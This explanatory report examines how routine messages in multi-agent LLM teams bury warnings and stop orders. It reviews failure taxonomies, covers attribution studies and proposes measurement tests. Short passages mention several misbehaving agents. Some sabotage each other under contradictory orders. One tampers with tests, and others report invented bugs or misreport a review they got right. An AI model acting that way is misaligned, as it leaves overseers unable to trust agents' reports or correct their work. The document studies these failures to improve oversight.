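# How Message Noise Among AI Agents Hides Important Requests

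## How an important message gets lost among AI agents

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes an instruction, software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. An agent team is several agents that work in a shared setting and exchange messages, whether or not they share a goal. Such teams already do long pieces of skilled work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 agents at the AI company Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line compiler without active human intervention. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

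Agents in a team coordinate by sending each other messages, most of them routine. A few are important requests, meaning that ignoring them would change the outcome. Examples are a warning, a stop order, or a question that must be answered before work can continue. Both kinds of message arrive as ordinary text, often through the same channel, and the agent receiving them can read only a limited amount.

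That limit comes from the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. Instructions, files, command results and messages from other agents all share it. When the window fills up, the software around the model drops older text or replaces it with a summary. Providers also charge for each token, a fragment of a word, that the model processes. For these reasons, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* that a large group of agents can deliver messages easily but has limited capacity to read them.

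Many teams have a lead that divides up the task and helpers that do the parts and report back. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the lead's weaknesses can become bottlenecks for the team, because helpers generally do not see the whole task. Martin's team had one lead and 999 helpers. Other teams have no lead.

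A direct message goes to one agent, and a broadcast goes to all of them. A shared board is a forum, database or file where agents post messages for others to look up. Martin's agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. A note on a shared board has no effect until another agent reads it.

### Three kinds of message noise

Message noise consists of messages the receiver did not need. It comes in three kinds.

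A duplicate repeats an earlier request or report, in the same or different words. For example, a helper asks the lead which database to use, gets no answer for a minute, and rephrases the question. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found that automatic software retries consistently gave the receiving agent a second copy of a request, whereas duplicated network packets did not give it a second copy. Agents built on the same model may add to the problem by making the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared codebase the same name. In another, agents sharing a job queue submitted 2.4 million requests in one run, of which the system accepted 117.

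A spurious message has no valid reason behind it. For example, a helper might report a bug that does not exist or send a billing question to the agent that handles page layout. The 2025 survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* traces some misdirected messages to outdated information about which agent has which expertise.

A cascade is a chain in which messages cause further messages. For example, one agent broadcasts that it has started on a module, 19 others acknowledge, and the first agent thanks each of them, which adds 38 messages that nobody needed.

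Noise and falsehood are different faults, though a spurious message, such as a report of an invented bug, has both. The fortieth report that all tests pass may be true, but the lead has no use for it. A single false report that the backup has finished can ruin the project while adding almost nothing to the traffic. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case of a harmful false message: a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and the agents after it order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks based on that figure. Reducing the number of messages would not have helped that company.

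Repetition can even help an agent detect false reports. Anthropic gave an agent four sources whose reports partly overlapped. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the overlap made its lies detectable. Two helpers who independently find the same danger therefore give the lead corroboration that one helper repeating itself would not, so a filter that deletes the second report as a duplicate discards evidence. An agent that discounts unusual claims resists a liar better, but it is also more likely to dismiss a true warning that only one helper sends.

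### One warning among 400 status updates

Suppose a team of 20 agents, one lead and 19 helpers, is moving a company's customer software to a new database. Each helper owns a part of the migration and reports its progress to the lead. One helper checks the script for the next step, finds that it will delete customer records that nobody has copied, and sends the lead a warning. Over the same period, the lead receives 400 routine status updates, about 21 from each helper. The warning looks much like these updates because it is also a tidy paragraph from a helper about the state of the migration.

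**The message may never arrive.** The connection can fail, the message can break the expected format, or the helper can address it to the wrong agent. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists transmission failures and malformed messages among the problems that developers report. Zhou and colleagues tested such faults by intercepting messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs and dropping, delaying, altering or shortening some of them. Among 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% failed silently, meaning that the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. Almost none of the silent failures came from messages that vanished. Only 2.3% of failures were silent when a request for action disappeared, and none were when the evidence due at a later stage disappeared. The figure was 76.2% when part of the content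 was missing, because the receiver accepted a readable message and went on.

The low figures for vanished messages probably do not apply to the warning. In those workflows, each stage waited for a message from the one before it, so a missing message stalled the work. The lead in the migration is not waiting for a warning, so nothing stalls if none comes. Partial delivery is bad in either case. For example, the lead may mistake a warning that loses its second sentence for a note that the script is ready.

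**It may wait too long.** Sreedhar and colleagues describe an inbox as a queue of waiting messages, *Q*, from which a reading rule *R* picks the set *A* that the agent reads at each step:

*A* = *R*(*Q*), with at most *b* messages in *A*.

If the lead reads 20 messages per step in order of arrival, and all 400 updates came in first, it reaches the warning on the 21st step. By then, a deletion scheduled for the tenth step has already happened. The network delivered the message and the lead was working through its queue, so nothing failed in the ordinary sense.

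Sreedhar and colleagues simulated groups of 1,000 to 16,000 agents in which a request expired if its recipient did not read it in time. Under heavy unwanted traffic, agents that read messages in arrival order reached none of the relevant requests. The researchers chose the traffic to produce that result, so it shows what overload does but not how often it occurs. In a smaller, more informative test, an agent had 32 messages waiting and time to read only four. When it read the newest first, it reached the relevant message in 9% of cases. Intermediaries make matters worse, because a warning sent through a deputy can be lost in either of two queues.

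**It may drop out of the context.** Once the lead has read the warning, a memory rule *M* decides what stays in the context *K* for the next step:

*K*(next) = *M*(*K* ∪ *A*), with a total length of at most *C* tokens.

The warning can fail here in two ways. The first is that other text can crowd it out even though it is still present. Sreedhar and colleagues found that 32 extra messages cut the accuracy of a small model's replies from 93% to 77%, while larger models showed no comparable loss. Crowding is therefore the lesser worry for a team that runs on strong models and handles about this many messages, though helper agents often run on cheaper models.

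Removing messages from an agent's context is more serious. In the same study, an agent arranging 20 meetings at once proposed times that invitees had already rejected about 11% of the time when it had the whole history in its context. With a small memory that dropped the oldest messages first, the figure was 97%. Keeping the whole history used 10.5 times as many tokens as retrieving only the conversation needed, which is why teams are tempted to trim it.

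Summaries carry a similar risk. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that what a model discards when it compresses text does not match what people would judge unimportant. In the migration, a summary of 401 messages might read "helpers report steady progress; one concern about the next script", which is accurate but does not mention customer records.

Agents can also fail to use information they already have. When Sreedhar and colleagues had an agent answer invitations while it could see all its earlier promises, in 60% to 69% of cases it still offered times it had already promised. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) likewise separates information lost in communication from failures to select and use what arrived, and finds that models can struggle even with complete messages.

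**Nobody may take responsibility.** The lead reads the warning, replies that it is a good catch and that someone should look into it before the next step, and returns to its plan. The helper assumes someone else will handle it and resumes its tests. Nobody tells the agent that runs the script, so the records are lost even though every message was delivered.

There is little direct evidence on this last failure. The closest comes from debates, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared failed debates with successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%. Agents failed to recover from an error, such as by ignoring another agent's correction, in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. The agents ran on open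 models much weaker than the strongest now available, and they were answering questions rather than dividing up work.

In Anthropic's tests, which used stronger models, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among the members. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running the other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. So agents may fail to volunteer a decisive fact, or to press it once the others agree. Neither study tested whether a warning sent to many agents leaves each one waiting for another to act. People can also receive a warning and let the work continue. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that on-call staff traced an alert about OpenAI's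 agents and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

### Why one remedy does not cover all four

The trace, the full record of a team's messages and actions, usually shows where the warning failed, and each point of failure needs a different fix.

| Where the warning fails | What the trace shows | What kind of remedy fits |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The helper sent it; the lead's inbox has no copy, or a shortened one | Receipts, resending, a second route |
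| Queue | It reached the inbox, but the lead did not read it before the script ran | Less traffic, or a rule that puts urgent messages first |
| Context | The lead read it, but a later summary omits it or blurs it | A separate list of open warnings that no summary can remove |
| Responsibility | The lead acknowledged it and no agent changed its plan | A named owner, and a hold on the script until the owner clears it |

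A remedy applied in the wrong place can do harm. Resending helps when the network has lost the message, but if the warning is waiting in a queue, every resend makes the queue longer. A helper that cannot tell which has happened will tend to resend either way. A larger context window keeps the warning in view for longer but does not establish who should stop the script, and naming an owner does not help if the owner has 400 messages to read first.

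Some experiments support matching the repair to the fault. Zhou and colleagues tested one protection for a workflow's execution and another for the evidence passing through it, and the two rescued different failed runs. The evidence protection worked only while some unaffected path to the information remained. In the study by Sreedhar and colleagues, a short list of promised times cut conflicting replies to 28% at the heaviest load. The right repair also depends on the agent's job, even when the loss occurs at the same point. In the same study, a memory rule that kept whole conversations together helped an agent organising meetings but served an invited agent poorly, because the invited agent's promises were spread across many conversations.

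### What this means for safety

Stop orders, reports of misbehaviour and questions to humans often travel through the same channels as routine chatter. In Martin's experiment, one shared database held instructions, tasks and notes. The helpers' prompt included an instruction to check with the lead if a task was unclear. If 999 helpers each asked one question an hour, the lead would receive about 17 a minute. A helper that noticed another agent tampering with the tests would report it to the same lead, unless someone provided another route.

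Agents in conflict also use whatever channel is available. Anthropic gave three agents contradictory orders to rewrite one program in different languages, and they began to sabotage each other. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents negotiated it through text files and commit messages (the short notes that accompany changes to code), and asked for a human to intervene. A person skimming the commit history for progress could easily miss these messages. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes how people now share workspaces with agents too. In a shared workspace, a question that needs a human decision may compete with routine updates for attention, as a serious alarm does in a plant control room during a flood of minor ones.

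Some controls work without anyone reading a message. In Martin's experiment, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. A check like that could block the deletion in the migration even if the lead never saw the warning, as long as it recognised the command as destructive. But a helper's question about which customer records the company must keep by law would still need someone to read and answer it.

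## What studies of failed agent teams found

The database migration above is invented, but researchers have also collected records of real failed runs and sorted them by what went wrong. In the main collection, 28% of the recorded failures came from agents that repeated finished work or did not know when to stop. Under 3% came from agents that withheld information or ignored another agent's input. However, the teams were small and the researchers had no category for an agent with too many messages to read, so the figures are better evidence about repetition than about lost warnings.

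### How to read a failed run

It often helps to compare what an agent worked out with what it sent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run by HyperAgent, a software-engineering team in which a Planner directs agents that search, edit and run code. The team had to fix a bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code. When given an unrecognised option, pylint printed a long technical error instead of the short, readable one users expected. The Navigator, which searches the code, found the responsible function and worked out a fix, but its message to the Planner named the file and the function and left out the fix. The Planner thanked it and proposed to investigate how to change the error handling.

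The Navigator's reasoning in the trace shows that the Planner was setting out to find an answer the team already had. A person who read only the messages would miss this and see two agents cooperating politely.

To find where a team lost a fact, a reader can follow that fact through the trace and ask:

1. When did an agent first have it, in a tool result or in its own reasoning?
2. Did the agent send it, to whom, and in what words?
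3. Was it in the receiver's context when the receiver next acted?
4. Did the receiver's next action change because of it?

In the pylint run, the Navigator never passed the fact on. Checking the receiver's context requires a record of the exact text the model received, because a message in the log may have dropped out of the context before the agent acted.

Reid and colleagues recommend having a separate language model scan the conversation logs for ambiguous questions, ignored requests and important information that agents did not share. They warn that the logs may show nothing wrong if an agent never sent the message that mattered, or if the receiver misunderstood a message without showing confusion. In such cases they suggest reading the agents' reasoning at the point of failure, or asking each agent what it knows about the state of the task.

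The report's hypothetical example of a misunderstanding involves a power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning fragile but no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean that the problem is over and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes another blackout. The second agent read the message and acted on it promptly, so a count of unread messages would have missed the failure. Because the example is hypothetical and the report's account of communication failures relies partly on Cemri and colleagues, the report is useful as a guide to what to look for, but it does not show how often such failures happen.

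### The MAST classification

Cemri and colleagues call their classification MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Its numbers changed between versions of the paper, and those here come from the third version (October 2025).

Six experts first read 150 traces from five frameworks, which are software packages for building agent teams. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without fixed categories and described the failures they saw until they found no new types. Three annotators then independently labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

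OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the failures in all 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, HyperAgent fixes bugs, and AppWorld operates everyday apps such as email and music players. AG2 solved mathematics and general-knowledge questions, while Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose teams. On traces that the experts had also labelled, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its labels were correct.

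| Group | Failure type | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent returns to an earlier state, as if recent exchanges had not happened | 2.8% |
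| | Unaware of stopping conditions | Agents continue when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Agents drift to a different problem | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not share something that others need | 0.85% |
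| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Agents stop before they have finished | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip some or all checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | Agents check the result badly | 9.1% |

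The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures that o1 labelled. They do not give the share of runs in which each failure occurred.

Five of the failure types relate to message noise: step repetition, failure to stop at the right time, conversation reset, withheld information and ignored input. Together they make up a third of the failures, with the first two accounting for most of these.

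An AG2 run illustrates the failure to stop, because every message after the first correct answer was noise. Two agents received a mathematics problem about gift bows that did not state how much ribbon was available. One agent correctly answered that nobody could solve the problem without more information. The other told it to keep solving. The first agent explained again that information was missing, and the other repeated its instruction word for word.

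The example of ignored input comes from a team whose agents review each other's work. The agents had to work out how many more hours a painter needs to paint 12 rooms at seven hours each, with five rooms already finished. One agent answered 14. Another sent it the correct answer, 49, with the working. The first agent reviewed that solution and got 49 when it repeated the calculation, but still reported a calculation error. It rated its confidence in this review at 10 out of 10 and kept 14 as its final answer.

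Withheld information can also create noise. In an AppWorld run, the agent handling the phone app did not tell its supervisor what format the username needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the team repeatedly failed to log in.

### How far the MAST figures can be trusted

MAST has no category for message flooding. Its "step repetition" category covers repeated work, which may or may not involve repeated messages. Flooding was also unlikely in the teams studied. ChatDev puts two agents in conversation at a time, and AppWorld's supervisor talks to its helpers one by one. An operator can't use a low share of failures from ignored input in such teams to estimate how often a lead with 400 waiting updates will overlook a warning.

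The boundaries between the types are also uncertain. Cemri and colleagues classify the pylint run, in which the Navigator did not share its fix, as a mismatch between reasoning and action. They classify a similar HyperAgent run, in which the Navigator did not share a fix for a different program, as information withholding. Some of the 13.2% of failures classified as mismatches may therefore be withheld messages, in which case the 0.85% for withholding is too low.

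"Ignored input" is a symptom with several possible causes. The message may have dropped out of the receiver's context, the receiver may have misunderstood it, or the receiver may have examined it and rejected it, as the painter did. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can look the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its history, and that an automated labeller may confuse failure types with similar symptoms.

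Most of the traces came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four hundred came from two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and the much weaker CodeLlama, which ran the same set of programming tasks in two frameworks. These runs help separate the effects of the model and the team's design. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100, in which o1 found each failure.

| Failure type | ChatDev with Qwen | ChatDev with CodeLlama | MetaGPT with Qwen | MetaGPT with CodeLlama |
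|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 97 | 35 | 99 |
| Unaware of stopping conditions | 94 | 97 | 3 | 76 |
| Conversation reset | 2 | 50 | 0 | 9 |
| Information withholding | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignored input | 2 | 42 | 12 | 40 |

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove the failures in MAST, because many of them come from how people design the teams. The ChatDev counts support this for repetition and failure to stop, since the stronger model did barely better than the weaker one on both. In MetaGPT, however, the stronger model almost eliminated the failure to stop. One possible reason is that ChatDev's agents talk in pairs until one of them writes an agreed end marker, whereas MetaGPT passes work along an assembly line with set procedures. Ignored input fell sharply with the stronger model in both frameworks, which suggests that this failure depends more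 on the model.

Changing the design also helped in a direct test. Cemri and colleagues altered ChatDev so that a run ended only when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or when the run reached a limit on the number of rounds. Successes on a set of 32 programming tasks rose from eight (25%) to 13 (40.6%). The result is encouraging, but the sample is small and the team still failed at most of the tasks.

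Repetition was a poor predictor of failure. In ChatDev, o1 found it in 20% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. Failure to stop and withheld information appeared only in failed runs, and Cemri and colleagues conclude that such failures are especially likely to make a run fail. The evidence for this is thin, because people had checked the outcomes of only 30 runs in each of the two frameworks compared. The rate of about 5% for withheld information therefore amounts to one failed run in each.

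### What later studies add

Later work has applied MAST to newer systems. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) used it on teams that learn their own communication structure and run on the open models GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. It kept the 14 failure types, so it also had no category for flooding. In a post with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, which is closer to what many working teams do than writing a chess program.

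Debates help narrow down why agents ignore input, because a debating agent that fails to use a correction has probably received and read it. Pitre and colleagues classified 3,211 failed debates, including some between newer open models such as GPT-OSS-120B. Agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. They kept a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error.

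Agents that had agreed too early ignored a later correction in 16.5% of cases, about 1.6 times the rate in comparable debates. A warning may also have less effect once a team has settled on a plan, although the agents in these debates were not carrying out plans or sending warnings.

When Pitre and colleagues increased the team from three agents to seven, the overall failure rate did not fall significantly. The agents made fewer reasoning errors, but the groups more often suppressed a correct answer that only a minority held. Letting agents look up documents helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required several facts. If a team keeps ignoring corrections, giving its agents a way to check the disputed fact may help more than sending them more messages about it.

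These studies leave open whether the volume of messages itself hides important ones. The 2025 survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* states that it does. It says repetitive content "obscures critical signals" and sometimes leads agents to repeat steps, and it warns that agents that work at different speeds can suffer from information overload. The survey cites three other works for the effect of repetition but measures nothing itself, so its claim is best treated as a hypothesis. The inbox experiments by Sreedhar and colleagues are more direct evidence, though extra messages in the context clearly harmed only a small model.

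### Finding the decisive error in a long record

Labelling a run's failures does not reveal which of them caused the bad result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as one whose correction would have saved the run. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, adjust the later steps accordingly, and call the new run *τ*(*i*,*t*). The error is decisive if

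*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*(*i*,*t*)) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the researchers take the earliest.

The Who&When test set contains 184 failures by 127 agent teams. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases, and the three sometimes disagreed before discussing a case. The test set omits most of Magentic-One's runs on one set of tasks because the logs were too long and complex to annotate.

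The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the mistake by reading the whole log at once, by going through it step by step until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The table shows the results when GPT-4o did not know the correct answer to the task, since someone monitoring a live team usually doesn't know it either.

| Method | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Longer logs: right agent | Longer logs: right step |
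|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

The short logs had at most ten steps, and on these every method found the right step less often than random guessing would. The longer logs had between five and 130 steps. On those with more than 90, all three methods had nearly zero accuracy in finding the exact step. The 400 updates in the migration example would make a longer log than any of these.

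Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step that caused it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may speak many times in a run, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. An operator who learns only that the lead agent was responsible still has to search everything it did.

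Results from 2026 are somewhat better. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method identified the right agent in 41% to 47% of the Who&When failures and the exact step in 22% to 27%. It came within three steps in about 60% of cases, but that figure overstates its precision, because a margin of three steps on either side covers most of a ten-step log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found step accuracy well below agent accuracy for every method it compared. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), many of a small Qwen model's guesses on the longer logs were more than 30 steps from the error.

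A larger successor, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This gives more reliable labels than having experts judge failures afterwards, because the inserted error is known to have changed the outcome.

Neither collection is well suited to studying failures caused by message noise. An error counts as decisive only if correcting that one action would save the run. If 400 updates bury a warning, no single update is decisive, because the lead would still read the warning too late with 399. The definition does cover a helper that sends the warning to the wrong agent, or a lead that reads it and carries on. Zhang and colleagues also assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, which leaves out teams whose agents all send messages at once.

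Automated attribution is more useful across many runs than for a single one. When Zhang and colleagues added up the guesses for all the Magentic-One failures, each of the three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though many individual guesses were wrong. An operator could use such totals to decide which agent's traces to read first.

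## Measuring the noise and testing whether important messages get through

The failure collections have no category for an overloaded reader, so an operator has to measure a team's traffic directly to learn how noisy it is. This involves logging the messages, grouping them by what they ask or report, labeling a sample by hand, and computing the measures. A log is less useful for showing whether the noise hides important requests, because real warnings are rare. To test for that, the operator can plant known requests and count how many the team acts on.

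### Logging and grouping the messages

Each log entry needs the sender, the receiver, the time, the full text and the cause, which is whatever prompted the agent to write, such as a failed test or a question from the lead. Recording the cause lets an operator trace a chain of messages back to its start and compute the reply factor, the average number of further messages that one message causes. The software around the model should record the cause when the agent sends the message, because an agent that explains itself later may give a plausible reason instead of the real one.

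It is also worth recording when the message entered the receiver's context and when the receiver first acted on it. Without these two times, a warning stuck in a queue looks the same as one that the lead read and ignored. A broadcast to 19 agents should count as one message sent and 19 delivered, because 19 agents have to read it.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that traces model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and stores matching traces of normal runs and runs with deliberate faults. Users have to compare the traces themselves.

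The operator then groups messages that ask or report the same thing. A workable rule is to group two messages if one answer or action would settle both. "Which database should I use?" and "Still waiting to hear about the database" belong in the same group. "Table A has no backup" and "Table B has no backup" differ by only one letter but need separate groups, because backing up one table leaves the other at risk. Software can propose groups, but a person should check pairs like these. The log should also mark independent reports of the same danger as corroboration.

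### Labelling a sample by hand

Grouping finds duplicates but misses other noise. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a run in which 45% of replies produced no progress. In some, an agent repeated that it was idle, which grouping would catch. In others, it congratulated a colleague on finishing task 9 and later on finishing task 10. Nobody needed these messages, but grouping would miss them because they differ. A person therefore has to read a sample and mark each message as needed, duplicate, spurious or a by-product of a cascade, and separately mark the important requests.

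Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, show how to do this at scale. They ran five kinds of three-agent team on mathematics, general questions and code, using two Qwen2.5 models, and collected 41,330 traces. Both researchers labelled a sample of 400 traces, drawn evenly from the different teams, models and tasks, at five to eight minutes per trace. They settled on five categories:

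- **Answer:** the agent's current decision.
- **Reasoning:** the steps that lead to it.
- **Verification:** a check of the reasoning or the answer.
- **Reference:** a mention of another agent's contribution.
- **Unchanged:** a statement that the earlier answer stands.

GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 92% of a held-out set (a kappa of 0.88) and then labelled all the traces. Reasoning appeared in 60% to 100% of responses, depending on the team and task, and answers in 46% to 100%. Verification appeared in 30% to 44% of responses in debates, but in less than 10% in teams that passed work along or revised it together, without assigned roles. Agents rarely stated that an answer was unchanged, and Chun and Ahmed conclude that teams keep refining finished work because they seldom discuss whether to stop.

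They also masked one category at a time, so that the other agents could not read it, and measured the change in accuracy. Masking reasoning often lowered accuracy, but masking answers often raised it, which suggests that repeated answers are partly noise. Some of the results are hard to believe. In one team, masking references lowered accuracy by 31 points, although references appeared in only 0.09% of the team's responses. Each run had at most nine responses, so the masking must have affected fewer than 1% of the runs. In another team, the original accuracy and the listed gain add up to 105%. These results are a poor basis for deciding which messages to cut, but the labelling method is still worth copying.

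The categories need changing for a working team. Chun and Ahmed's agents were answering test questions, so no category covers a warning, a stop order or a question that must be answered before work can continue.

A random sample of about 400 messages can estimate the share of a common type of message to within five percentage points, but it is a bad way to find warnings. If one message in 401 is a warning, as in the migration example, a random sample of 400 has a 37% chance of containing none.

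### Four measures

Let *N* be the number of messages in the log and *G* the number of groups, so that each group is one distinct request or report. The duplicate share is

*D* = (*N* − *G*) / *N*.

The number of messages per distinct request is

*m* = *N* / *G*,

counting only messages that make requests. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* includes a run in which one agent sent the same message in 13 consecutive rounds. For those messages *m* is 13 and *D* is 12/13, or 92%.

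The miss rate is

*M* = important requests not acted on in time / all important requests.

The deadline has to come from the task. In the migration, the deadline is the moment the deletion script runs. A message also counts as missed if it arrives after the team has stopped work, which does happen. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* that leads that kept working while their helpers ran often acted on partial results or ended the task before the helpers had finished.

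The time to acknowledgement is

*T* = time of the receiver's first reply − time of sending.

The median is the best summary of reply time, provided it counts requests that never got a reply as "longer than the run". Suppose a lead answers four of ten requests within a minute and never answers the other six. The average over answered requests is under a minute, which looks excellent, even though the median request got no answer.

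### Why volume alone misleads

Suppose team A sends 400 messages in a day, of which 380 are distinct, and acts on all ten important requests. Team B sends 100 messages, of which 40 are distinct, and misses four of its ten important requests. Team A has a duplicate share of 5% and a miss rate of zero, while team B has a duplicate share of 60% and a miss rate of 40%. An operator who watched only the message count would try to fix team A, even though team B is the one missing important requests.

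Studies of real traffic have found the same. In *CooperBench* (2026), coding agents used their messaging tool heavily but coordinated badly, because repetitions, unanswered questions and false information filled the channel. The content of their messages mattered more than the volume. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had conflicting edits in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Agents that asked more questions tended to be the ones already in trouble, so a rise in questions may be a useful warning sign even when the total number of messages is steady.

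A low message count can also be a bad sign, because it doesn't show whether agents failed to send something important. In *s³* (2026), each agent in a team held a number that the others needed. Early in training, 37% to 42% of agents whose first turn was interrupted by a teammate's notification never sent any message, compared with 11% to 13% of the others. The agents that sent nothing read their inbox and often planned to send their number, but finished without doing so and guessed the numbers they were missing. The interruption may not be the whole cause, since an agent that thinks for longer is more likely to be interrupted.

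### Message density and redundancy

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to relate message traffic to results. It compares single agents with four team structures across nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair, for 260 combinations. Every structure had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The researchers measured message density, which is the number of messages between agents per reasoning turn, and redundancy, which is the average similarity of the agents' outputs. To compute redundancy, they turned each output into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and compared the lists.

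The table gives their values. The column for messages per run multiplies density by the number of turns.

| Team structure | Messages per turn | Turns | Messages per run | Redundancy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0 | 11.4 | 0 | 0.48 | 37.0% |
| Peers that debate | 0.41 | 26.1 | 10.7 | 0.50 | 47.7% |
| Lead and helpers | 0.39 | 27.7 | 10.8 | 0.41 | 46.3% |
| Lead and helpers that also message each other | 0.24 | 44.3 | 10.6 | 0.46 | 45.2% |

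Single agents solved 46.6%. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the three structures that exchange messages,

*S* = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(*c*),

where *S* is the share of tasks solved and *c* the message density, and concluded that the benefit of more messages levels off near 0.39 per turn. An operator should not use that number as a target. The researchers assigned each structure a single density for all six sets of tasks, so the curve has only three distinct densities behind it. For the last row of the table it gives 33%, well below the actual 45.2%. In their broader statistical model, neither density nor redundancy had a detectable effect on its own.

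The table is more useful for showing what such measures capture. The three structures that communicate each sent about 11 messages per run, far too few to flood a team. The last of the three has a low density only because its agents took more turns. Independent agents have a redundancy of 0.48 even though they send no messages, so redundancy here reflects similar work rather than duplicate messages. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues define redundancy differently, as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed.

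### Planting known requests

An operator can directly measure how often routine messages hide important requests by adding known important requests to runs with increasing amounts of routine traffic and counting how many the team misses. An operator could test the migration team as follows.

1. Write a set of different warnings, each with one correct response that software can check, such as holding a particular script.
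2. Collect routine updates from earlier runs, so that the traffic looks normal.
3. Run the same task with 0, 100, 200 and 400 updates, adding one warning per run at a random point before its deadline.
4. Keep the model, the prompts, the reading rule, the context limit and the amount of reasoning the model may do the same throughout.
5. Count a miss whenever the correct response has not happened by the deadline, and plot the miss rate against the number of updates.

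The runs with no updates show how often the lead misses warnings for reasons other than noise. Reducing traffic will not fix those misses. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, a model received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions about it correctly. With a larger reasoning allowance, it answered all 25 correctly.

The test also needs runs without a warning, because a lead that stops every script would never miss a warning. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) offers a good model for these controls. Zhu ran a team until one agent was about to act, kept everything before that point fixed, and then gave the agent the real message from its colleagues, no message, or a neutral message in the same format. Software scored the agent's action by its effect on a simulated workplace, so a reassuring reply earned no credit.

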